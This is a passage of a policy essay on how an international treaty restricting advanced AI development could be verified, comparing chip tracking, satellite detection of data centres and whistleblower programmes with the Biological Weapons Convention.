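Such research would be valuable, but it might weaken an agreement. Suppose it cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.05. Each state then loses 5 in a race instead of 20. But *q* is now below 1/11, so each state will build regardless of what the other does, and two states that had been abstaining, and losing nothing, may start to race. If researchers have only convinced governments that *q* is 0.05 when it is still 0.2, each state will lose 20 in the race.

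This is a reason for states to agree in advance on what would count as solving the problem, since otherwise the state most eager to build AGI will be the first to announce a solution. It is not an argument against the research, because a race may happen anyway and would be far less deadly at the lower figure.

### Checking data centres and checking laboratories

Few governments would accept an AGI treaty that, like the BWC, had no inspections. A state that agreed to stop would want much better evidence that its rivals had stopped too, and could probably get it for the largest projects.

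Germ weapons require little that is scarce or easy to recognise. According to CEPA's James Lewis, earlier efforts to restrict them even considered limits on breweries, because the equipment can also produce biological agents. Advanced AI, by contrast, depends on specialised chips from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, and that three companies make the memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, but they could not track anthrax this way, because a laboratory can grow more of it from a small sample.

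Finding the chips that buyers already have is harder. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. The chance of finding a hidden site from space depends mainly on its size, because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less.

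Whether that is good enough depends on the limit governments choose. Four proposed agreements would forbid training runs that use more than a set number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. The table below gives the size of each site in H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The assumed speed is 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of the rated speed.

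| H100s | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very large cooling and power equipment | 7 hours | About 10 months |

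A cheater could break the strictest limit in a month with equipment that would look normal on a supermarket roof, but to break the loosest it would have to build something big enough to notice or wait many years. Governments would also have to lower the limit over time, as researchers learned to train capable systems with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does.

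A government that tried to hide a site would do better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites, which nobody had seriously studied before as a hiding place.

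Even a data centre in plain view could be used to break the rules, because satellites cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six other ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could use the last three fairly soon, but cheats could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

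Some of that work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what passes in and out of a declared site, though it does not deal with undeclared ones. States could also start inspecting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready to use, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can at least count AI chips and check whether the recorded work accounts for the time the chips were running, whereas a biological inspector who arrives after a clean-up may find only a vaccine laboratory.

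AI research is much more like biology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers need larger experiments to test whether many of their ideas work at full scale, and those are easier to detect. But a country could keep to a limit on computing, continue improving its methods in secret, and be ready to move quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union kept factories on standby for much the same purpose.

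People may be the best source on hidden research, as they were on Biopreparat. Scher would offer informants money and asylum for their families. He draws partly on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, few enough for governments to interview many of them. This advantage may not last if AI systems do most of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who could reveal it.

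Governments would still have to agree to all this, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes slow progress in the current talks on strengthening the BWC. By the second day of the August session, delegates had provisionally approved about 90 per cent of a draft report. But the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section, and Iran and Russia had objected to the draft at recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any one of them can block the result.

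An AI agreement would also need a way to act on inspectors' findings. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the design of that mechanism to others. A treaty that copied the BWC's complaint procedure would give vetoes to the United States and China, the two countries others would most want to inspect.
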